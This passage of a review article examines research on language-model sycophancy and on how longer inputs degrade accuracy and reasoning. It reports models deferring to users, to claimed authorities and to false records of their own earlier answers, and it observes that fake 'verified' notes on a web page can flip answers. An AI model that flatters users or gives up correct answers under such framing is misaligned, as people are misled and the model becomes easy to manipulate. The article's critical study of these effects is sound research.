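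Accuracy fell most, by 29 points, when the prompt attributed the claim to the user and the model together. Seo and colleagues call this the strongest driver of sycophancy, but their prompt is a poor test of it. It reads "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" The literal answer to that question is X, even if X is wrong. They also tried a fairer test, "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?", but they attribute the large effect mainly to the first version.

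### A view presented as the model's own

A prompt can also say that the model itself holds an answer. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models about 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether breaking a promise is acceptable if it prevents serious harm. Each model answered on a scale from 1 to 7. They then chose a position the model had not preferred and added it to the prompt. They counted the model as adopting this position if it now gave the position a higher probability than the answer it had originally preferred.

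When the prompt said "Note that your previous answer was" and gave the new position, GPT-4o adopted it 90% of the time. When the prompt said that "Some people think" the position "is reasonable", GPT-4o adopted it 29% of the time. The two prompts differ in wording as well as in who holds the position, and an earlier answer is a firmer claim than a view that some people find reasonable. A second experiment kept the phrase "previous answer" and changed only whose answer it was.

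| Model | The model's own | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The effect was much weaker in the other five models, which Wang and Koch describe as newer. These models adopted an answer presented as their own earlier one between 12% (GPT-5.4) and 42% (Qwen-3.7-Max) of the time. The gap in adoption rates between answers attributed to the model and to another AI shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

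In a test on 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the position 81% of the time when the prompt included both "Note that" and "your", 24% with only "your", and 13% with only "Note that". Wang and Koch conclude that "your" causes the effect. This is true on average across the four models tested, but GPT-4o's high rate required both.

These dilemmas have no correct answer, so a changed answer isn't an error in the way that "22 ribs" is. But the prompt contained a false statement about the model's past, which a model in a new conversation can't check. A model that tries to stay consistent with its earlier answers will match the false record and contradict the answer it would otherwise have given.

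Wang and Koch also report that 26% to 47% of adopted positions survived a counterargument in seven models, and 86% did in Qwen-2.5. They compare this to human commitment, but the comparison is doubtful because each counterargument came in a separate call that repeated the original cue. The model had no memory of adopting the position, so the result may show only that the cue still worked despite the counterargument.

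### An author's nationality

Who is said to hold an answer can affect how a model judges it, even when that source is not an authority on the question. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 political and health topics. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions that varied the stated author. The conditions included no author, "a person", a person from China, France or the USA, and another language model.

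When the statements had no named author, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing them to a person from China lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. On that topic, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by under 3, while Mistral's change was not statistically significant. The direction of the effect depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans.

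The models' explanations suggest why their ratings changed. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when its author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale infer that the models judge how well a statement fits the views they expect of the author's country. If so, the models are not answering the question in the prompt. The author's nationality is not a good reason to reject an argument, and people often give more credit to someone who argues against the view expected of them.

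Three of the four models agreed with a text less when told they had written it, the opposite of what Wang and Koch found. The tasks differ, since these models rated a text, while Wang and Koch told models how they had answered the same question before. Models therefore do not always favour what is attributed to them.

### Whether the model is trying to please the user

In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, claims from experts, textbooks and several agreeing sources influenced models more than the user's own belief did, though the user's belief had more influence than an unnamed third party's. They think a common explanation of sycophancy gives the user too large a role. In that explanation, people rate agreeable replies highly, so training on their ratings teaches models to seek approval.

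The researchers also tested prompts in which a professor endorsed one wrong option and the user endorsed another. They swapped the options and the order of the statements to cancel out any preference for a particular answer. When the models abandoned their correct answer, they usually chose the more credible source's option over the user's, often by a large margin. This is hard to explain if the models change their answers mainly to please the user.

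In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues told the model either that the user would read its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the model that only factual correctness counted. The user's wrong belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both.

This null result would mean little if the models had ignored the description of the audience, so the researchers checked this with a second task in the same prompt. The model could choose RELAY, which earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, or SAFE, which always earned 0.4. The better choice therefore depended on the audience. In other versions, SAFE was better whether or not the user received the reply, to catch models that always chose RELAY when the user was the audience. Shapira and colleagues report that the models understood who the audience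 was and used this information when it mattered.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a model has the right answer but withholds it from a particular reader. Training for approval may still matter, because it could leave a habit of agreeing regardless of who is reading. Telling the model that only correctness counted may also have weakened any tendency to please in both conditions.

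### When a changed answer is right

Shapira and colleagues propose judging a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. Bayes' rule provides a standard for this. Counting every change as a failure would give a perfect rating to a model that never revised its answers, even though such a model could not benefit from a textbook, a search engine or a user who knows better.

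Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 80% sure of A. A source that is right 90% of the time says B. In 100 such cases, A is correct in 80, and the source wrongly says B in 8 of them. B is correct in the other 20, and the source says so in 18. The source therefore says B in 26 cases, and A is correct in 8 of those:

P(A | source says B) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

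The model's confidence in A should fall from 80% to about 31%, and it should answer B. Its original answer may have been right, but keeping it would be a mistake given the evidence it had. The table shows how the result depends on the source and the model's initial confidence.

| Source is right | Starting at 80% on A | Starting at 99% on A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 80% | 99% |
| 60% | 73% | 98.5% |
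| 80% | 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 31% | 92% |

With two options, a model should switch to a source's answer only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. A source that is right half the time should therefore have no effect. Shapira and colleagues told models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time and found that the models followed it more often as the figure rose, as they should. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time does better than guessing and provides a little evidence. But a model can still move too far toward the source's answer, and checking this requires knowing how confident it was to begin with.

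The same reasoning applies to the authority-bias results. Without a note, OLMo-3.1 was wrong on 53% of two-option questions, which is no better than chance. If its confidence matched its accuracy, following a source described as verified was reasonable, and its 83% flip rate is not much of a fault. Grok 4.20 was right about 91% of the time and still flipped on 87.5% of its correct answers. On average, that would be justified only if the note was more than 91% likely to be right. A verified source might be that reliable, but the prompt only claims that the source is verified.

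#### What the rule does not excuse

The source's reliability has to be real, or at least credible. Suppose that half of all notes claiming verification come from a source that is right 90% of the time, and the rest are right only 50% of the time. A note is then right 70% of the time, and a model that was 80% sure of A should fall only to 63% after reading a note that contradicts A, so it should keep its answer. If a model takes the word "verified" at face value, anyone who can write a web page can change its answers.

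Bayes' rule also allows only one update for each piece of evidence. If a user who is right 60% of the time says B, the model's confidence in A should drop from 80% to 73%. If he repeats himself three times, that adds no evidence, so the confidence should stay at 73%. A model that wrongly treats all four statements as independent will drop to 44% and switch to B. The model's own earlier answer isn't new evidence either when it rests on the same information.

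The rule also does not justify giving the new answer without mentioning that it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. A model that assigns 31% probability to A should say that B is more likely but that its own knowledge favors A. Answering only "Humans have 22 ribs" hides this conflict from the reader, even if following the source was reasonable.

### Designs that separate evidence from deference

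*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more a claim changes a model's answer when it comes from the user than when it comes from someone else. It uses questions without certain answers, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. The researchers asked each model for the probability of an outcome using three prompts. The first gave no opinion, the second added that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and the third replaced the name with "I".

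The shifts are measured in *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A shift of 0.62 raises a probability of 50% to 65%, and a shift of 0.08 raises it to 52%.

| Model | Shift when a third party believes it | Further shift when the user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
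| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All five models shifted more toward an answer when it was attributed to the user than to a third party, and each difference was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini's shift for the third party was about four-fifths as large as its shift for the user, so a test without the third party would have greatly overstated the user's special influence. The extra shift for the user is not purely sycophancy, because a user may know more about his own negotiation than a stranger called Emma does, in which case his opinion deserves more weight.

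Atwell and colleagues also compared the models with Bayes' rule directly. They asked each model how likely an outcome was before seeing some evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They used these numbers to calculate what the model should believe after seeing the evidence. The method works for moral questions because it uses only the model's own estimates and doesn't need a correct answer.

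The calculation uses the evidence in the scenario but not the user's opinion, so it counts any movement caused by that opinion as a departure from the ideal, even though Atwell and colleagues begin by arguing that an opinion can be evidence. They report that a user's opinion increased the error when a model's estimate was too high and reduced it when the estimate was too low. The first result follows from arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is too high must make it worse. The second shows that an unjustified change can bring an estimate closer to the right number by accident.

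Tests also need both correct and wrong claims. Seo and colleagues count separately how often a wrong claim spoils a right answer and how often a right claim corrects a wrong one. Shapira and colleagues used equal numbers of both cases and found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from reliable sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Much of its resistance to users was therefore resistance to new information in general, rather than lower sycophancy.

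Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. Shapira and colleagues tried some system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user, but the models also became less willing to accept reliable sources. Across the methods they tried, the drop in deference to users and the drop in acceptance of reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for two open ones. A developer who measured only agreement with wrong users would have seen only the improvement.

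A more direct test would give the user and an outside source the same record of accuracy. One prompt would say "I have been right on 90% of questions like this, and I think the answer is B", and the other would attribute the same record and answer to a reference book. If the model's initial confidence is known, Bayes' rule gives the size of the correct shift, and any difference between the two prompts is an effect of who is said to hold the answer. However, a model may reasonably doubt a person's claim about his own accuracy more than the same claim about a book, so the researcher would also have to ask the model how far it believes each record.

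## Experiments that lengthen the input

Lengthening a prompt can change a model's answer even when nobody in the prompt offers an opinion. The number-sequence test added only two integers, while later experiments added from a few hundred to several hundred thousand tokens. Most of these experiments measure accuracy rather than changes in individual answers. Many also change something besides length, because a longer input usually contains more distracting text, puts the facts further from the question or gives the model more work to do.

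### The same facts in more text

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote 300 true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, one paragraph states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, another states that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The people are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. Levy and colleagues put each question's two paragraphs into inputs of about 250 to 3,000 tokens and tested five models, including GPT-4, at temperature zero.

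Average accuracy fell from 92% without padding to 68% at 3,000 tokens, so padding changed at least 24% of the answers. It changed at most 40%, because the models must have been right both times on at least 60% of the questions (0.92 + 0.68 − 1).

The researchers used three kinds of padding:

| Padding | Content | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Copies of the two key paragraphs | Combine the facts |
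| Similar | Paragraphs about other people, from other questions of the same type | Find the facts and combine them |
| Unrelated | Text from books | Find the facts and combine them |

Repeating the relevant text lengthens the input without making the model search for the facts or adding irrelevant material that could distract it. Accuracy still fell as the input grew, although it fell less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than it did with irrelevant padding. Difficulty in finding the facts therefore can't explain the whole loss. But an input that repeats the same two paragraphs about a dozen times is very unusual, and some of the loss may come from that.

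Levy and colleagues also moved the two key paragraphs. Accuracy fell as the input grew, wherever they were placed, and was often highest when they came last, next to the question. It dropped sharply when other text separated them. In most models, unrelated book text lowered accuracy more than similar paragraphs did, contrary to what the researchers expected. One possible reason is that they had excluded similar paragraphs that mentioned the people in the question, so the model was unlikely to mistake the remaining ones for evidence.

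With longer inputs, some models lost accuracy partly because they more often replied that the text didn't contain enough information, which counted as wrong. Some also answered "false" more often, although half of the correct answers were "true".

### Length without search

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, checked directly whether models could find the facts. They put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end and essays in between, and asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy on MMLU was 24.2% lower than without the essays. The model recited and solved the problems in separate requests, so it may not have found the facts when solving a problem, even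 though it could.

The researchers then made the filler less distracting. These are the results for Llama and a 7B Mistral model with 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spaces between the facts and the question | Falls of at least 7 points, and 48 for Llama on adding three numbers |
| Spaces before both | Falls of up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral |
| Text between them that the model can't access | Falls of 8 to 50 points |

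Du and colleagues conclude that length alone harms performance, but each version of their experiment also changes something else. When the model can't access the filler, it works from the same text as in the short prompt, and only the numbered positions of the facts and the question are further apart, so this version tests distance. Putting spaces before both the facts and the question keeps that distance constant, but hardly anyone sends a model 30,000 spaces, and such inputs were probably rare in training. The results are good evidence that these two models can lose accuracy even when they find the facts, but weaker evidence of how much an ordinary long document would reduce accuracy.

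The commercial models in the study did better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3 on programming and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The figures for Claude are doubtful because the rows for addition and programming are identical, which suggests a copying error. Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to about 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of the replies probably contained no readable answer.

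A simple remedy was to have the model recite the facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without filler, its accuracy with the same method was 76.2%.

### Text that competes with the evidence

Several studies from 2026 keep the total length constant and change only what the filler contains. *MUDDLE* (2026) adds either random documents or documents of matching length that are on the same topic but don't contain the answer. GPT-5 mini stayed near its original score with random documents and lost more with the on-topic ones, though the difference was small and varied between models. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026), the largest drop occurred when the filler had the same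 format as the evidence.

They also give a mathematical reason. Suppose a model scores each passage for how well it fits the question and relies on the highest-scoring one. The correct passage's score has an upper limit, but the best score among N wrong passages tends to rise with N, just as the tallest person in a large crowd is usually taller than the tallest in a small one. If the wrong passages' scores follow a bell curve, the expected best is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above their average. This limit is 3.0 for 100 passages and 4.3 for 10,000. To keep accuracy constant, the correct passage's lead over that average must grow roughly in proportion to √(log N).

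In this model, N counts only passages that could be mistaken for the evidence. If the question is about a customer's account number, a list of other customers' account numbers adds a lot to N, while a chapter about bridges adds almost nothing.

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on factual questions for many combinations of input length and share of hard distractors, with easy distractors making up the rest. These data let readers separate the effect of the amount of confusing text from the effect of total length. If the passages have similar lengths, each row below has about 13,000 tokens of hard distractors.

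| Input length | Share that is hard | Accuracy | Accuracy with only easy distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 80% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 12.0 |
| 32K | 40% | 75.0% | 88.0% | 13.0 |
| 64K | 20% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 11.0 |
| 128K | 10% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 14.5 |

The same amount of hard text lowered scores by 11 to 14.5 points at every length. Making an easy input eight times longer lowered them by only 3 points. That drop could be chance, since the scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests they come from about 200 questions.

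Removing filler from the input is a similar test. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), Claude Opus scored 95% to 100% on a simple question about a fact in 32,000 tokens of text. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length without regard to content reduced the score to 30%, because the cut often removed the fact. Cutting only irrelevant text kept the score at 95%.

#### Very long inputs

*GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks of linked items in much longer inputs. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%. Neither change was statistically significant. A fall from 71% to 60% would have been significant if there had been 200 questions at each length, so the test was probably too small to rule out a sizeable loss. The experiment also had no short input for comparison, so accuracy may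 already have fallen before 200,000 tokens.

Losses are larger with ordinary documents than with random filler, perhaps because adding documents also adds passages that resemble an answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents didn't mention. Each score uses the model's best temperature and hardware for that length, so these settings may differ between a model's two scores.

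### Longer inputs that are harder tasks

Some studies compare short and long inputs without keeping the task the same. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 500 questions about passages averaging 1,000 tokens and 500 questions about stories averaging 95,000 tokens. It argues that using texts at their natural length gives stronger causal evidence because padding and cutting can introduce errors. But the two sets come from different tests, so a lower score on the stories may only mean that their questions are harder.

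Adding more items to a task also makes it harder. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly on its own. All the models did noticeably worse above 200 items, and their success rates were below 20% with 2,000 items.

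Much of this decline would occur even if length had no effect. If a model judges each review correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it judges all 200 reviews correctly only 13% of the time. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, but the task is still much harder than judging one review. Chen and colleagues compared the effects of length and the number of items and found that the number of items mattered more, even when they substantially increased the length.

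The number of facts a question requires may also matter. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), irrelevant text lowered accuracy much more on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, than on SQuAD, where one passage is usually enough. This is consistent with Levy and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell more when they separated their two key paragraphs.

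### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and irrelevant text in the prompt can shorten that reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five such models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, first alone and then after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. Each problem appeared whole at the end of the prompt, so the model didn't have to search for anything.

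| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The reasoning became 14% to 51% shorter. On a set of easier mathematics problems, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5's reasoning by 18%, and longer passages shortened it by about half. Using olympiad lemmas and their proofs as filler had nearly the same effect on the two models the researchers tested, so the cause is not specific to Shakespeare.

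The accuracy losses in the table are small enough that some could be due to chance, especially for Gemini. To check this, Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the problems 50 times each, with and without the Shakespeare text, on Gemma and GPT-OSS. They grouped the problems by how often the model solved them without it. Accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems. Chance alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because problems that looked hard through bad luck should improve on a second attempt.

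#### Less checking

The models shortened their reasoning mostly by doing less checking after a first answer. When a problem followed text from Shakespeare's plays, Qwen3 32B's reasoning was 12% shorter before the first possible answer and 36% shorter after it. The reasoning rarely mentioned the plays, and then only to dismiss them, though it once briefly raised the possibility that a mathematics problem came from *Coriolanus*.

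The researchers then took reasoning that was almost complete, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. The model finished its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt, 26% with 128 tokens of irrelevant text and 46% with 16,000. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" also became rarer. The reasoning before the cut was identical in every case, so the difference must come from the rest of the prompt.

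Shorter reasoning probably explains some but not all of the lost accuracy. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma's reasoning, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed, so the extra text also made the second check less effective. Qwen3.5 scored 68.5% with the text and 69.3% without it, both well below its original 74.5%.

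They also trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text. After this training, its reasoning was almost as long with Shakespeare as without it (2,806 tokens against 2,869), but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. When the prompt demanded maximum effort, GPT-OSS wrote about 14% more both with and without Shakespeare, so the relative reduction in length stayed at 51%.

### The number of turns and what they say

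Earlier turns in a conversation also lengthen the input. Rodionov and colleagues tested their effect by having the models solve an unrelated problem first. On graduate-level science questions, this cut Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning by 74%, from 12,927 to 3,334 tokens, whereas 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare cut it only to 10,922. The earlier problem and its solution are presumably much shorter than 64,000 tokens, so a previous turn can affect reasoning in ways that length doesn't explain. Gemini's accuracy fell by less than one point. On the olympiad problems, however, the earlier turn shortened all five models' reasoning less than Shakespeare did.

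Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, varied both the number of turns and their content. They asked three small open models 999 factual yes-or-no questions, either immediately or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The models could also answer "I don't know". The earlier turns were of four kinds:

| Earlier turns | Example |
|---|---|
| Procedural | "Confirm you will read the question carefully before answering." |
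| On the topic | A request to explain biofuels before a question about ethanol |
| Unclear | The same requests about invented terms |
| Misleading | A request to promise not to say "Yes" just to please the user, when "Yes" is correct |

The effect of adding turns depended on their content and on the model. Longer procedural conversations improved the ratio of right to wrong answers in all three models. Longer misleading conversations worsened it in Qwen2.5 and made that model less likely to answer "I don't know". In Phi-4-mini, the ratio improved slightly even with misleading turns, and "I don't know" became more common. If more turns were harmful in themselves, accuracy should have fallen in all four cases.

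Neergaard and colleagues intended the procedural turns to test length alone, but these turns contain useful instructions not to guess, to rely on widely accepted facts and to interpret the question literally. A 21-turn conversation contains many more of these instructions than a 6-turn one, just as a longer misleading conversation puts more pressure on the model. The study shows that the content of the turns can reverse the apparent effect of length. To isolate the effect of the number of turns, the researchers would need earlier turns that are unrelated to how the model should answer, such as a discussion of a recipe.

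Another approach is to shorten a long conversation and see whether performance recovers. In *FronTalk* (2026), models build a website over several turns, and the input can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse in later turns. In a subset of 12 conversations, cutting earlier text improved its results, even with a limit of 10,000 tokens, but it still did worse than when it received the task in a single turn. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the loss. However, cutting text may also remove instructions the model needs, so the turns themselves may not have caused the rest.

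### Whether stated views drift

Questions about gun control or moral dilemmas have no answer key, so accuracy can't measure whether a model's opinions change. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked for their views again. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed.

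| Model | After a debate | After persuasion | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The debates and persuasion were about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, while the reading and research were about politics, so the first two columns can't be compared directly with the last two. Random variation is unlikely to explain why 13.5% of GPT-5's answers changed after reading, because it would also have affected the answers after research, and only 1.7% of those changed.

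The changes do not show that length alone moves opinions. A debate contains arguments, which may give a model good reason to change its view. In the reading experiment, views tended to move towards the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues also varied the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. More reading generally produced larger shifts for conservative texts, but for progressive texts the shift came early or not at all. If length were responsible, the two kinds of text should have had similar effects. The models mostly started with progressive views, so conservative texts had more room to change them.

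The researchers then hid the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Even with 200 sentences hidden, 90% of Grok 4's views shifted after it read conservative texts. The researchers attribute this to the general framing of the material, which is plausible because a conservative book would still have a conservative framing without its passages on abortion. Their main experiments don't include a neutral text of the same length, such as a gardening manual, which would show how much the views change when the text has no political content.

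#### When an early instruction wears off

A longer conversation can also weaken the effect of an earlier instruction. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) told a model to express either strong support for benevolence or strong opposition to it, then asked 100 questions in a row without repeating the instruction. In both cases, the answers gradually moved towards neutral. The researchers shuffled the questions and repeated the whole conversation 50 times for each setting, so the order of the questions can't explain the trend. But the experiment doesn't separate two possible causes, because as the conversation gets longer, the instruction gets further away and the model also sees more of its own answers.

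Some apparent drift happens too quickly for length to be a likely cause. *Model vs. User* (2026) measured how strongly models expressed certain values over ten turns. In one condition, one model's score fell from 2.10 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. Llama 70B's score fell more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama 8B's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Even when the researchers gave the assistant no instruction about values, it often expressed a value strongly at first and then moved towards the simulated user's milder position. The user's messages are a more likely explanation than the amount of text.

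By contrast, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports little drift in simulated people who talk to one another. Only 1.9% of those played by GPT-4o changed their position under the stricter of two measures. However, the paper compares each person's first two conversations with the complete history, which includes those two, so drift looks smaller than it would in a comparison of early and late conversations. The models also shifted the values of the simulated population as a whole, even though few individuals changed.

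### A test that would isolate length

Isolating the effect of length requires changing only the amount of neutral text while keeping the question, the evidence and their relative positions the same. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) comes close to this. In its test, the model has to find the code in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" within a long input. The total length and the position of the sentence stay fixed while the surrounding text changes from neutral to competing, so any difference in the results comes from the content. Comparing the neutral version with a short input shows the effect of length. However, the task only requires the model to find a number, so a similar design with reasoning problems would be more informative.

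These experiments need more than one kind of neutral text, because a model may react to something specific about the text rather than to its length. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded questions about Korean spelling with Korean prose, English translations, symbols and lists. Gemini models were fairly stable, but some others did much worse with English padding in particular. A researcher who had used only English padding would have attributed the drop to length. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) also varies the filler, using solved mathematics problems, unsolved ones and ordinary prose at three lengths.

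A good test could use these versions of each question:

| Version | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|
| Short input | The starting point |
| Long input with neutral prose | The effect of length |
| Long input with neutral lists or code | Whether the type of filler matters |
| Long input with text that resembles the evidence | The effect of competition at the same length |
| The same neutral prose, divided into turns | The effect of a conversation at the same length |

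Each version should appear twice, once with the filler before the question and its evidence and once with the filler after them, to check whether the filler's position matters. Placing filler between the evidence and the question would test the effect of separating them.

The researcher also needs to run every version more than once and compare answers question by question. Since baseline variation can depend on length, rerunning only the short prompt is not a sufficient control. Let F(short, long) be the probability that one answer to the short prompt differs from one answer to the long prompt, and let F(short, short) and F(long, long) be the same for two runs of one prompt. The flips due to length are then:

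F(short, long) − ½ [F(short, short) + F(long, long)]

This equals half the sum of the squared differences between the answer probabilities under the two prompts, ½ [(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p_K − q_K)²], where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K possible answers under the short prompt and q₁ to q_K are their probabilities under the long prompt. It is zero only if the two prompts give the same answer probabilities.

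Suppose padding has the same effect as the new speaker in the earlier example, raising the probability of "no" from 0.70 to 0.85. An answer to the short prompt then differs from an answer to the long prompt 36% of the time, which is less often than two answers to the short prompt differ from each other (42%). But two answers to the long prompt differ only 25.5% of the time. The average of the two rerun rates is 33.75%, so padding adds 2.25 percentage points of disagreement. Detecting an effect this small would take many questions and runs.

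## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can read the probabilities of the answers it didn't print. These can show that a new speaker or a page of padding affected the model even though its answer stayed the same. Researchers can also read the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token while producing an answer, and change them partway through a run to test what the answer depends on.

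### Ranking the answers a model didn't give

Bartsch and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that settles on one continuation of an ambiguous number sequence has also considered the others. They counted a correct alternative as considered if the model gave it more probability than every wrong answer. If S is the sequence, C is the set of correct next numbers, and c′ is a correct number that the model didn't output, the condition is:

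P(c′ | S) > P(z | S) for every number z outside C

OpenAI's interface gave probabilities as natural logarithms, which are negative and closer to zero for likelier answers. The slides *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency* include an example that fails the test:

| Next number | Correct? | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | −2.32 | 9.8% |
| 5 | No | −8.57 | 0.019% |
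| 7 | Yes | −11.32 | 0.0012% |
| 12 | No | −15.14 | 0.00003% |

The model ranks 6 highest, but it ranks the wrong answer 5 above 7, which is also correct. The slides' passing example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, is less useful because both of its rules continue with 5, so there is no alternative to consider.

In the published test, text-davinci-003 usually passed for next numbers but passed at most 30% of the time for rules. Bartsch and colleagues suggest that alternative rules may be harder to work out than alternative numbers. They made the rule question multiple-choice so that the answer took only one token, because a written-out rule takes many tokens and averaging their log-probabilities had given noisy results in the early work.

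A pass shows only how the answers rank by probability. In the table, 7 has a log-probability of −11.32, or about 1 in 82,000, and it would still have passed if the wrong answer 5 had scored lower. Bartsch and colleagues conclude that models place significant weight on alternatives, which ordinary sampling might pick. Their figures make this doubtful for a typical alternative. The median log-probability was about −13.8 for correct numbers that the model didn't output and −20.7 for wrong ones, or roughly one in a million and one in a billion. The model clearly separated correct numbers from wrong ones, but sampling would almost never produce the median alternative.

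A greedy answer can be stable even when the model's probability is divided among several answers, but the rank test doesn't measure that division. If a model continues 7, 11, 15 with 19, the test gives the same result whether 15 had a probability of 0.40 or 0.000001 as the next number, so measuring the division requires the probabilities themselves.

The test also covers only one model, because OpenAI provided token probabilities for none of the others. Its interface listed only the five most likely tokens, and an alternative answer missing from the list counted as a failure if a wrong answer was on it. Finally, the test assumes that higher probability means stronger belief. A number can rank highly for other reasons, such as being common in the training text or already appearing in the prompt. For example, the alternative answer to 7, 11, 15 is 15, which a model that tends to repeat the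 last number would rank highly without using any rule. Looking at 8, 12, 16 would help check for this, because repeating 16 fits none of the templates.

### Removing a direction from the activations

A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations for every token. Kumar and Chopra, whose "verified source" notes led models to change many correct trivia answers, used activations to test whether models handle a wrong claim the same way when it comes from a source as when it comes from a user.

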